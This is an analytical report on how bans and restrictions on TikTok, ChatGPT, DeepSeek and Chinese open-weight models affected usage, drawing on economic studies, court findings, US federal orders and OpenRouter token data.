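TikTok reported more than 170 million American users before the shutdown and more than 200 million when the sale closed. The company may have counted users differently each time, but independent surveys by the Pew Research Center also found growth, from 33% of American adults in 2023 to 37% in the first half of 2025.

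The threat of fines deterred hardly any users for long, but it helped force the change of owner that Congress had asked for. Without the threat, ByteDance would have had little reason to sell, and the 14-hour shutdown showed that suppliers took it seriously. But the threat lost much of its force once the government promised not to collect the fines, and the final terms were easier on ByteDance than the law's wording suggests.

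### Half a day without TikTok

The shutdown was too short to change many habits, but it shows unusually clearly where users go first. Much of the evidence comes from a competition case. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington rejected the US government's claim that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had an illegal monopoly. Meta had argued that people readily swap its apps for TikTok and YouTube.

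Depending on the measurement, Americans spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram during the shutdown than during the same hours on earlier weekends. Teenagers doubled their Instagram time. Facebook use rose by 10% or 12%. YouTube's analysts looked separately at people who tried to open TikTok, found it down and opened another app within five minutes. Those people spent the most time on Facebook, followed by Instagram and then YouTube.

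Facebook's first place is hard to reconcile with Instagram's much larger percentage increase. Across all Americans, both could be true only if people normally spent around five times as long on Facebook as on Instagram. The analysts may have counted different groups of users, so the order of the two apps is less certain than the overall shift to Meta. Evidence of this kind helped Meta in court, but YouTube's figures support the same conclusion, and YouTube had no obvious reason to favour a competitor.

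RedNote, a Chinese app similar to Instagram, got much of the press attention. Tomé found that American look-ups for TikTok alternatives, mostly RedNote, were up to 116% higher on 15 January, before TikTok shut down, than a week earlier. Some users had evidently moved to another Chinese service in protest or as a precaution. But RedNote started from a small American base, so even a doubling could amount to a tiny share of TikTok's audience. The law named only ByteDance's apps, and the president would have had to designate RedNote separately for the law to cover it.

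Advertisers moved as well. A study by Donati and Fong at Columbia Business School, later published in a scientific journal as *The cost of banning TikTok*, tracked about 30,000 advertisers on Meta's apps in the United States and 32 comparison countries. Meta's American advertising prices rose by 10%, according to PPC Land (2025). Extra viewers give Meta more advertising space to sell, which should push prices down, so demand from advertisers must have grown faster than the space. The shutdown lasted only a few hours on a holiday weekend, so the study can't show what prices would do after a permanent ban, when advertisers would have time to find other outlets.

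Winkler, Hotz-Behofsits and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok Promote or Cannibalize Music Streaming?*, used streaming data from ten countries and found that not every service gained during the American outage, as paid music streaming fell. They had seen a similar pattern in 2024, when Universal Music withdrew its songs from TikTok for three months. Compared with similar songs from other labels, Universal's biggest TikTok hits lost listeners on Spotify, while most of its catalogue barely changed. Some TikTok creators switched to other labels' music, though this displacement was limited. During the outage, people apparently moved from TikTok to other video apps and then had fewer new songs to look up.

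### India's full ban

India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on 29 June 2020, two weeks after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on the two countries' border. TikTok had about 200 million Indian users. App stores removed it, internet providers blocked it and TikTok shut off its Indian service. India made the ban permanent in 2021, and users had years to settle on other apps, unlike in the American shutdown.

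John List, an economist who testified for Meta in the competition case, estimated how much Meta gained. He built a comparison group out of other countries, weighted so that their combined use of Meta's apps before the ban matched India's. The judge's ruling gives the results nine months after the ban:

| Change in time spent | India | Comparison countries | India relative to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
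| Facebook | More than +60% | No change | More than 1.6 times |
| Instagram | +150% | About +25% | About 2 times |

Facebook use in India had already risen by more than 20% after two weeks. Among teenagers, who were probably the most likely to have used TikTok, 12% more opened Facebook each day, and the average teenage user spent 27% more time there.

The method removes worldwide trends, such as extra screen time during the pandemic, but not changes specific to India at the time. Instagram launched Reels, its copy of TikTok's short videos, in India about a week after the ban. Part of Instagram's gain therefore came from a new product, although Meta would probably have won fewer users with Reels if TikTok had still been available. The percentages also don't show what share of TikTok's lost hours went to Meta. Indian start-ups launched their own short-video apps, YouTube introduced Shorts that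 September, and some former users must have watched less.

Still, the Indian effect was large and kept growing for months, whereas students on American campuses hardly seem to have changed their viewing. Part of the reason is that a student who quit TikTok on their own would leave friends behind on the app, while in India everyone had to leave. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27 when a ban looked likely. Participants valued other social apps more if everyone had to give up TikTok than if they alone did. Experiments that pay individuals to quit an app may therefore understate how much a national ban would shift use to rival apps.

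Creators had a harder time than viewers, who needed only a new app. A creator with a million TikTok followers had to start from zero on Instagram. Indian press reports describe some creators who rebuilt their audiences and others, often from small towns, who never recovered their income. These individual stories don't show which outcome was more common. The American law required TikTok to give users copies of their videos and account data on request, or face fines of up to $500 per user, but creators could not use those copies to transfer their followers to another app.

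Nepal banned TikTok from November 2023 to August 2024. *Regulating Social Media* (2025), a survey of 108 people there, found that they mostly turned to Instagram and Facebook, where Reels offered similar short videos. More than 80% said they used Instagram both before and after the ban, so most already used a substitute. Some missed TikTok's recommendation system.

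## Blocking a hosted chatbot: ChatGPT in Italy and the DeepSeek app

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on its maker's servers, so the company can switch it off for a whole country, as TikTok did with its app in India. But users who lose access to a chatbot don't lose friends or followers with it. They only need another chatbot, or a connection that appears to come from another country.

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. It saw no legal basis for OpenAI, the chatbot's American developer, to collect huge amounts of personal data to train it. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and restored access on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns. Researchers could not see how many Italians kept using ChatGPT during the block, so they counted software developers' output instead.

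### Italian developers and their neighbours

Programmers store code and work on it together on GitHub, a site whose public records show what each user did and when. Three studies compared the change in Italy with the change over the same period in other European countries. That way, if output fell in all the countries because Easter was near, for instance, the shared drop would not count as an effect of the ban.

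Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 1,800 developers in Italy and 6,400 in Austria and France. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the Monday and Tuesday after it. Their main measure was whether a developer published a release, a packaged version of a program that other people can install. Developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile became about half as likely to publish a release. They found no significant effect over the next three working days.

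The halving means that only about a dozen fewer developers in Italy than expected published a release each day, because about 2.4% of these developers published one on a given day and fewer than 1,000 of them were in Italy. The margin of error for the halving runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. Other measures of output did not change significantly, and developers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

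Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that developers had lost two days looking for ways around the ban. On Monday 3 April, searches for VPNs (tools that hide a user's location) were 52.2 percentage points higher in Italy than in a comparison group built from other EU countries, and 20.6 points higher over the whole week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9.4%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. These figures don't show how many people got round the ban, because people also use both tools for many other purposes. Google also publishes searches on a scale relative to their peak, so 52 points could represent a few thousand people or a few million.

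### Two later studies that disagree

A year later the same economists replaced their study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison group and counted releases together with other kinds of work. It found no significant overall effect on output in the first four working days of the ban. Developers with newer accounts became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to mistakes by ChatGPT, and cite a study in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong.

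Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Italian output, measured by new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban and then recovered. Output from the newest quarter of accounts fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned, while output from more experienced developers did not change significantly.

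| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8,200 | 36,000 | 88,000 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban covered | Five working days | Four working days | All four weeks |
| Overall effect | Releases down by half for two days, among developers with an organisation | None | Output down 6.4% |
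| By experience | Fall mainly among older accounts | Newer accounts did better | Newest accounts did much worse |

The two studies' results in the last row conflict. Part of the reason may be that one study defines beginners as the newer half of accounts and the other as the newest quarter. The choice of comparison countries may also matter. The longer period studied by Bonabi and colleagues does not explain the conflict, because they found a fall of about 8% in the first week alone, which includes all four days in the 2024 study. Nor does the choice between measuring how much people produced and whether they produced anything, since newer accounts did better on both measures in the 2024 study.

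Both estimates are fragile. When Kreitmeir and Raschky drop their correction for trends that differed between Italy and the other countries, Italian output appears to rise by 5% during the ban. In Bonabi and colleagues' study, output was close to normal in the second and third weeks and fell by about 7% in the fourth. That week included Liberation Day, which fell on a Tuesday, and many Italians probably took the Monday off too. The study adjusts for public holidays but not for extra days off. The estimated fall of 6.4%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 10%, is still the better guide to the ban as a whole because it covers all four weeks.

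### Why circumvention hides part of the effect

All three studies treat every developer in Italy as cut off from ChatGPT. Some never used it, and others found a way round the ban, so the average mixes people who lost the tool with people who did not:

measured effect = share who used ChatGPT × share of those users who stayed cut off × effect on each of them

If half of Italian developers used ChatGPT and 40% of those users got round the ban, a measured fall of 6.4% in output would mean that the developers who lost access produced about 21% less (0.5 × 0.6 × 21% ≈ 6.4%). These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

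Circumvention pushes an estimate of the ban's effect towards zero, whether the effect is positive or negative. If losing ChatGPT helped beginners, as the 2024 study found, the estimate understates the gain because some people got round the ban. However, time spent looking for a way back in is lost output, so it can make the first days look worse.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs made little difference. They repeated their analysis using only the first week of the ban, when they thought few people would have had a VPN, and got similar results. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so the first week is a poor test. Kreitmeir and Raschky give a better reason to think that many developers stayed cut off, which is that many employers forbid VPNs on work computers.

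Switching to another AI tool would hide part of the effect in the same way. Kreitmeir and Raschky believed that developers in Italy could still reach two rival chatbots, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, but Bonabi and colleagues found that neither had launched in Europe yet. Their own list of alternatives leaves out Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which already ran on an OpenAI model and which the Italian order did not cover. They did test for a move to GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as the programmer types. Output fell by 5.2% in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects where it supported none. They considered the two figures similar and concluded that few people had switched. The gap is well within the margin of error, but some switching would produce a gap in the same direction.

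These studies are dated. In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT was much weaker than today's assistants, and developers had been using it for only four months. A ban on a current model would hurt developers more and give them a stronger reason to get round it, but they would also have many more alternatives.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI has never made ChatGPT available in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs that scientists there used it anyway. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before the chatbot's release, trained software to tell the originals from the polished versions, and ran it on preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

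By August 2023 the software flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where ChatGPT was available. It had mistakenly flagged 2% to 4% of abstracts before ChatGPT existed, but that error rate is far too low to explain the 22%. The block therefore did not keep Chinese scientists away from AI writing tools.

It is much harder to tell whether the block reduced their use. The cleanest test covers the ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major public rival. There was no significant difference between countries with and without access, but hardly anyone was using it for abstracts yet. If 1% of abstracts in open countries involved ChatGPT and a block halved that share elsewhere, the gap would be half a percentage point. The margin of error for biology and medicine was nearly two points either way, so the test would have missed even a very effective block.

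Up to March 2024, use was higher in the blocked countries, by 7.9 points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points in the other fields, mostly computing, mathematics and physics. Chinese scientists had legal alternatives for part of that period, because the search company Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the Chinese public at the end of August 2023. The gap appeared before Ernie's public release, but the later months add to it.

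Chinese scientists may also have wanted ChatGPT more, because most of them write papers in a foreign language. Bao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. However, China produced more than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries, so this is close to a comparison of China with its neighbours, and it can't separate the effect of the block from China's other differences. For example, if 30% of Chinese abstracts would have involved ChatGPT without a block, then the block prevented about a quarter of that use, and the published figures would be the same.

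In 2024 the researchers wrote that restricting ChatGPT by country "has proven ineffective in science", but in the journal version a year later they wrote only that such restrictions "appear ineffective" (abstract reprinted in Price, *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, 2025). Scientists are also unusual users because publishing in English matters a great deal to their careers, so a block that fails to stop them could still deter people who are merely curious.

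### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot became a worldwide success after the company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, used web traffic estimates for 135 countries and found that Chinese chatbots' share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in two months.

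By the end of January, the Italian authority that had acted against ChatGPT had also blocked DeepSeek's chatbot. Taiwan, Australia and some American states only banned it from government devices, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. There seems to be no public count of Italian users before and after the block. People in Italy could still use DeepSeek's technology without its app, because the company publishes its models for anyone to download.

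South Korea's measure was milder. DeepSeek agreed to pause downloads while it worked with the privacy regulator, and its apps left the country's app stores on Saturday 15 February, according to the Associated Press's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*. About 1.2 million South Koreans had used the app on their phones in the fourth week of January, making it the most popular chatbot after ChatGPT. Those users could keep the app, as DW reported in *DeepSeek* (2025), and others could still use the website, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). Like TikTok's absence from American app stores, the suspension mainly affected people who did not yet have the app.

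In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had broken privacy rules (Lee and Yim, 2025, *Data protection authority finds Deepseek breached user data privacy rules*). Downloads resumed that month, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and let users refuse to have their data sent to China and the United States, according to The Annapurna Express' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*.

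Some people who wanted DeepSeek may have gone to ChatGPT instead. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads*, ChatGPT had 760,766 daily users in South Korea on 16 February, 829,459 on the 17th and 855,979 on the 18th. The newspaper linked this rise of about 95,000 to the suspension. But 16 February was a Sunday, and people use chatbots more on working days. DeepSeek's apps had also left the stores the evening before, so the figure for the 16th doesn't show ChatGPT use before the suspension.

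ChatGPT was growing quickly anyway. Its weekly users in South Korea rose from around 1.5 million at the turn of the year to 2.09 million in the week of 10 February, and almost all of that rise came before the suspension. Worldwide, its weekly users rose by a third between December and February.

A count of DeepSeek's own South Korean users would be more useful, but it would also need a comparison group, because interest in DeepSeek was fading even where nobody had restricted it. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* reports that average monthly downloads in China fell by more than 72% from the first quarter of 2025 to the second, from about 81 million to under 23 million. KrASIA's *DeepSeek chatbot loses ground in China* (2025), which uses data from the same research firm, reports that the number of users there fell by only 9%. A similar drop in South Korean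 downloads could therefore have happened without any suspension, and it would have been a poor measure of how many people still used the app.

Wang and Siler-Evans found the same decline worldwide, with Chinese chatbots' share of visits falling back to about 6% by August 2025. The gains had been smaller in Europe, Australia and East Asia than in Africa, the Middle East and South America, but this is not good evidence that blocks worked, because poorer countries generally took up Chinese chatbots faster and most European countries had not blocked DeepSeek.

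Their data would also give a misleading measure of the South Korean suspension's effect, because they cover websites but not phone apps. If someone could not download DeepSeek's app and opened its website instead, that visit would appear in the data as growth.

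## Chinese open-weight models in American companies

Even where DeepSeek's app is blocked, American companies can run its open-weight models themselves or rent them from an American host. Amazon and Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 model to their cloud services within days of its release. The Chinese developers Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) also publish open-weight models.

A private American company can legally use any of these models for work unconnected with the government. Officials have restricted the government's use, extended some restrictions to contractors, and hinted that more may follow.

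### From device bans to the defence act

Texas, New York and Virginia had banned DeepSeek from state devices by 11 February 2025, Inside Global Tech reported. The Commerce Department banned it from its devices that year and the Navy told its members not to use it, according to *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026).

Two early Senate bills went further. CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes one that would have removed the app from every executive agency's devices, much as Congress had done with TikTok. The other, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. Violators would have faced the criminal penalties of export control law, up to 20 years in prison, and the ban might have applied to someone who downloaded a free model.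 Neither bill has become law.

The first federal statutory restrictions came with the 2026 defence act, signed on 18 December 2025. AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, reprints the main provision in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The provision gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek from its systems, and barred contractors from using such AI on defence contracts. It also covers High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and companies in which High Flyer holds at least 20%. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for research, security testing and mission-critical work.

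For all other Chinese developers, the Secretary only had to consider a ban. If the department issues one, contractors must follow it too. In late July 2026, the only department ban on a Chinese developer mentioned in Senator Tom Cotton's letter to the Commerce Secretary was still the one on DeepSeek (Cotton, 2026).

A separate provision, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, covers the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run. It applies to the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application or service. The wording matters because a company that downloads the model's parameters may never use the application.

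| Rule | DeepSeek's own app | DeepSeek model on an American server | American product built on a DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's device ban | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Intelligence provision | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Defence provision | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Homeland Security order of July 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

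### Pressure on companies without a ban

The Trump administration came close to much broader measures in 2025, when an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. By June 2026 the administration still had not listed them, because it feared friction with Beijing, according to a Reuters report summarised in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

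Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes other plans that officials dropped. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an official warning about Chinese AI developers. The Commerce Department drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios's anonymous sources attribute the reversals to officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation, while Reuters's sources pointed to Beijing. Both motives may have played a part.

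The liability rule would probably have reduced use more than the other plans. An Entity List entry would not have made it illegal to download DeepSeek's models, though cautious corporate lawyers might have treated it as a ban. Axios overstates the legal effect when it describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access. A liability rule would have put the large cloud companies in the position Apple and Google were in with TikTok.

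Instead, the pressure has come through procurement rules, talk of the Entity List and public criticism of companies that use Chinese models. One of Axios's sources called this "slower and more durable" than a ban.

Members of Congress have written to Airbnb and to the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool, about their use of Chinese models. Cotton also named both in his letter of 29 July 2026. He proposed extending the restrictions on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and banning contractors across the government from using them. He did not specify whether the ban would cover only contractors' government work or their whole business. If it covered their whole business, as Section 889 does for Huawei equipment, the roughly 988,000 companies that already certify their telephone equipment would also have to find out which models their software uses.

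The General Services Administration's rule is narrower. Since 19 October 2026 it has had a standard contract clause that applies when the government buys a language model or a product that contains one. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause excludes AI that contractors use only internally. Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data.

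Under the clause, a contractor need not pass on the terms about origin and foreign control if a model's developer publishes the training code and data as well as the parameters. A model with only its parameters published gets no such exemption, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. DeepSeek and most other Chinese developers do not publish their training data, so their models are not exempt. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes its own models, had argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

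### The Homeland Security order on DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek is dated 24 July 2026, but the department did not publish it in the Federal Register until 20 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order does not apply to national security systems or the most tightly held classified systems. It also does not restrict private companies or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

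An agency that wants to keep a product can request an exception within 60 days of the order's issue. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. The notice does not specify how to count the days, so the department could accept requests until 19 December if it counts from publication. The agencies presumably received the order in July, but a supplier whose product contained a DeepSeek model would have had no public notice in time to ask its customer to apply by the September date.

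Agencies must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That phrase could mean several things:

- The product sends requests to a DeepSeek model while it runs. The supplier can check this from its code and its bills.
- The product contains a model that somebody made by training a DeepSeek model further. The supplier will know if it did the training itself, but may not if it bought the model.
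- The product contains a model that learned from text a DeepSeek model wrote. Even the model's developer may not know how much of its training data came from there.
- A programmer used a DeepSeek model to write some of the code. Hardly any company keeps records that would show this.

The first two meanings seem the most likely, because the fourth would cover a huge amount of ordinary software. But a supplier that wants to be safe has to consider them all. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) called these third-party products a major tracking challenge.

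A press report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) also warned that agencies might be using DeepSeek without knowing it through services such as OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway, which give developers access to many companies' models through one connection. The risk seems smaller than this suggests, because the OpenRouter routing that the report describes chooses the host for a model the customer has already picked. An agency would use DeepSeek unknowingly only if it let the service choose the model too, or bought an application whose developer had made that choice.

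There is little evidence that federal agencies widely used DeepSeek before the order. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Defense Department employees had used the chatbot on work computers for at least two days before the department began blocking it. Several agencies then blocked it on their own. The department published no inventory with the order. The order probably resembles the 2017 order against Kaspersky, which also came after the largest departments had acted. Its main effect may be on what agencies buy next, and on suppliers who were thinking of putting a DeepSeek model into a federal product. One possible example, mentioned in Cotton's letter, is Microsoft, one of the largest federal suppliers, which was considering DeepSeek as an option for Copilot Cowork, its AI assistant for office work.

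### What American companies use

Cotton's letter repeats an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models, which he takes from a paper for a congressional commission on China. The number probably goes back to Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who told *The Economist* in 2025 that startups using open models had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one. Casado later explained that only 20% to 30% of startups used open models at all. On those figures, the share of all startups using Chinese models was

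0.8 × 20% to 0.8 × 30% = 16% to 24%

That is still a lot of companies, but less than a third of the figure in the letter. It also describes startups that one investor had met, so it is more an impression than a survey.

Large companies used Chinese models much less. Menlo Ventures, another investment firm, surveyed nearly 500 American managers responsible for buying AI in November 2025. It estimated that open models accounted for 11% of large companies' use, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese models for about 1%. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models, so it had an interest in this result. The survey is also a year old, and Chinese models have improved a great deal since.

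Some well-known American companies have been open about using Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service assistant relied heavily on Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. Airbnb used 13 models in all, including some from OpenAI. Ordinary Americans show less interest, at least in DeepSeek. Farrell notes that DeepSeek is outside the top ten in a YouGov ranking of public opinion about AI tools, though the ranking doesn't measure use.

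No survey seems to have followed the same American companies before and after the restrictions. Cloud companies could supply better numbers, since they know how much of each model their customers rent, but Amazon and Microsoft do not publish these figures.

### Tokens and dollars on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from dozens of companies, publishes far more detail. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. According to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026), open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. The table combines these shares with the platform's totals.

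| Tokens per week (trillion) | 1 December 2025 | 23 November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 1.7 | 195 | about 115 times |
| Closed models | 3.7 | 55 | about 15 times |
| All models | 5.4 | 250 | about 46 times |

The use of closed models grew fifteenfold even as they lost a large part of their share. Some customers moved work from closed models to open ones, but most of the growth in the use of open models must have come from work that nobody was doing on the platform a year earlier.

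Much of that work comes from AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. Agents sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. They reread their instructions, files and earlier results at every step, so an average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from an account that behaves like a person. Text the model read rather than wrote made up 99% of agents' tokens. A developer who runs an agent overnight can therefore add more to the count than thousands of people who chat with a model all day.

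Closed models still received nearly three quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter in late 2026. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (Chen, 2026), an article on a Chinese state website, reports that writing and changing software was the platform's largest category of spending in November. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending, and a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came second with 10.1%, so customers do not use Chinese models only for cheap work.

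OpenRouter's figures make it possible to estimate the difference in price. In the week of 9 November, agents paid an average of $0.12 per million tokens and accounts that behave like people paid $0.41, which works out at roughly 18 cents for the platform as a whole. Open-weight models had 73% of the tokens that week. If they received a quarter of the money, the average prices per million tokens were:

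- open-weight models: 0.25 × 18 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 6 cents
- closed models: 0.75 × 18 ÷ 0.27 = 50 cents

At these prices, a company whose agents make a million average-sized requests a month would pay about $5,000 with open-weight models and $43,000 with closed ones. The difference overstates what a company would save by switching, because customers tend to use closed models for harder tasks, and a stronger model may need fewer steps. Still, a company would need a strong reason to give up a saving anywhere near this size, and the government's measures give companies without federal contracts almost none.

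Low prices also explain why agents and open models grew together. An agent may reread the same files a hundred times, which would have been too expensive at the prices of a few years ago. The average price of a token on OpenRouter fell 84% between January and late November 2026, partly because customers moved to cheaper models.

### DeepSeek's growth after the order

DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose in the weeks around the order's publication. In the week of 5 October, its V4.1 Flash model processed 41 trillion of the platform's 172 trillion tokens, or 24% (Chu, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, 2026). In the week of 16 November, two DeepSeek models processed 65 trillion and 15.4 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 38% together (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026).

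The October figure covers only one DeepSeek model, so the comparison is a little unfair. But any other DeepSeek model must have had fewer than 8.3 trillion tokens that month, or it would have been in the top five. Adding one just below that level would raise the October share to 29%, so DeepSeek's share very probably grew.

These numbers don't show that the order failed, because it binds civilian agencies, whose use would be too small to notice in them. If 10,000 federal employees had each used a million DeepSeek tokens a week through OpenRouter and all stopped on the same day, the platform would have lost 10 billion tokens a week, about 0.01% of DeepSeek's total in November.

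In OpenRouter's previous yearly study, a little under half of the tokens came from customers in the United States. Even if every American customer had given up DeepSeek in October, growth elsewhere could have hidden part of the loss. The platform particularly attracts developers who compare prices and switch models easily. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from a developer, rent a model from a large cloud company or run their own copy, so Yicai Global warns against reading them as market shares.

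DeepSeek released a new model at about the same time. V4.1-Flash-1017, whose name suggests a date of 17 October, was the model with 65 trillion tokens in November. The older V4.1 Flash fell from 41 to 15.4 trillion over the same weeks. Many customers had therefore moved to the newer version. Chu quotes a Chinese analyst, Tian Feng, who found DeepSeek's growth especially notable because the company had raised its prices significantly in mid-August. But the increase applied to its flagship models, and the growth came from the cheaper Flash line, so this is weak evidence that price no longer matters.

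The order could still have discouraged private American companies by making them wonder whether a ban on contractors would follow. The worldwide total can't show whether it did. A good test would compare American and foreign customers' use of DeepSeek, and of Chinese developers the order does not name, before and after 20 October. OpenRouter probably has the billing data for this comparison. Worldwide, customers were not leaving DeepSeek for other Chinese developers. Usage of the other Chinese models among the platform's leaders fell from about 46 trillion tokens in the October week to 31 trillion in the November one.

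Press comparisons of Chinese and American models on OpenRouter also need care. Yicai Global and Chu both report that Chinese models have processed more tokens than American ones every week since early May 2026, nearly three months before the order. The totals, which were 111 trillion and 19 trillion for the week of 16 November, count only the nine most-used models. Closed models, most of them American, handled about 50 trillion tokens a week in November, so the 19 trillion leaves out most American traffic. Chinese models still had at least 53% of the platform's traffic, up from between 6% and 13% in February, according to figures that Chu attributes to CNBC.

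The measures may have slowed adoption by American companies, but any slowing has been small compared with the effect of better and cheaper models.

### A Chinese model inside an American coding tool

Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and presented it as its own. Within a day or so, a user found an internal name in Cursor's software that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi and trained the model much further. It said the Chinese original accounted for only about a quarter of the computing work behind the final model, and one of its founders called it a mistake not to have mentioned Kimi from the start.

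Composer 2 reached its users through a chain of companies, most of them American. Moonshot trained Kimi and published its parameters. Cursor trained it further to make Composer 2, which it ran through Fireworks, an American hosting company. Programmers at other companies then used Composer 2 to write software. According to Cotton, large defence contractors used it to build software for the Pentagon. The programmers would have seen only Cursor's name, and the Pentagon would have received code with no trace of any model in it.

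Cursor's case differs from that of the relabelled DJI drones because Kimi was not under any American restriction, so Cursor had no rule to avoid. Moonshot also publicly congratulated the company and called the use authorised. The Kimi licence requires large commercial products to display the model's name, which would have disclosed more about its origin than any American rule then required, but Moonshot's arrangement with Fireworks seems to have made this unnecessary.

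If Cursor had started from a DeepSeek model, the rules on DeepSeek would have treated its product in different ways. A defence contractor may not use AI "developed by" DeepSeek, and lawyers could dispute whether that describes a model for which an American company did three quarters of the computing. The Homeland Security order would clearly have covered it, because Cursor would have developed it using DeepSeek, but a civilian agency could follow the order only if it knew where the model came from.

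A model's origin is also harder to detect than a drone's, because further training changes a model's answers and users normally see only the answers. Cursor had left the original model's name in its software, but a company that wanted to hide a model's origin would be more careful.

Congressional letters give companies a reason to hide their use of Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive volunteered the information about Qwen in an interview, and Cursor admitted using Kimi after a user noticed it. Companies that used Chinese models and kept quiet had much less reason to expect a letter. Some companies may respond by giving up the models, but it is easier to stop talking about them. A later survey could therefore find fewer companies admitting to using Chinese models even if use had not fallen.

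### The security case and the objections to it

Most of the Homeland Security order's reasons for removing DeepSeek's products concern DeepSeek's own service. Its servers are in China, where the law gives the state wide access to companies' systems. The service collects personal information when a user opens an account, and may track users' devices. Employees' prompts could reveal sensitive information about government programmes. The order also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

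None of these reasons applies to a DeepSeek model on an American server, yet the order bans that too. Bot Mutiny reports only one reason that supports the wider ban, which is that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Hosts can scan a downloaded file for malicious code, but harmful behaviour in the model is much harder to find.

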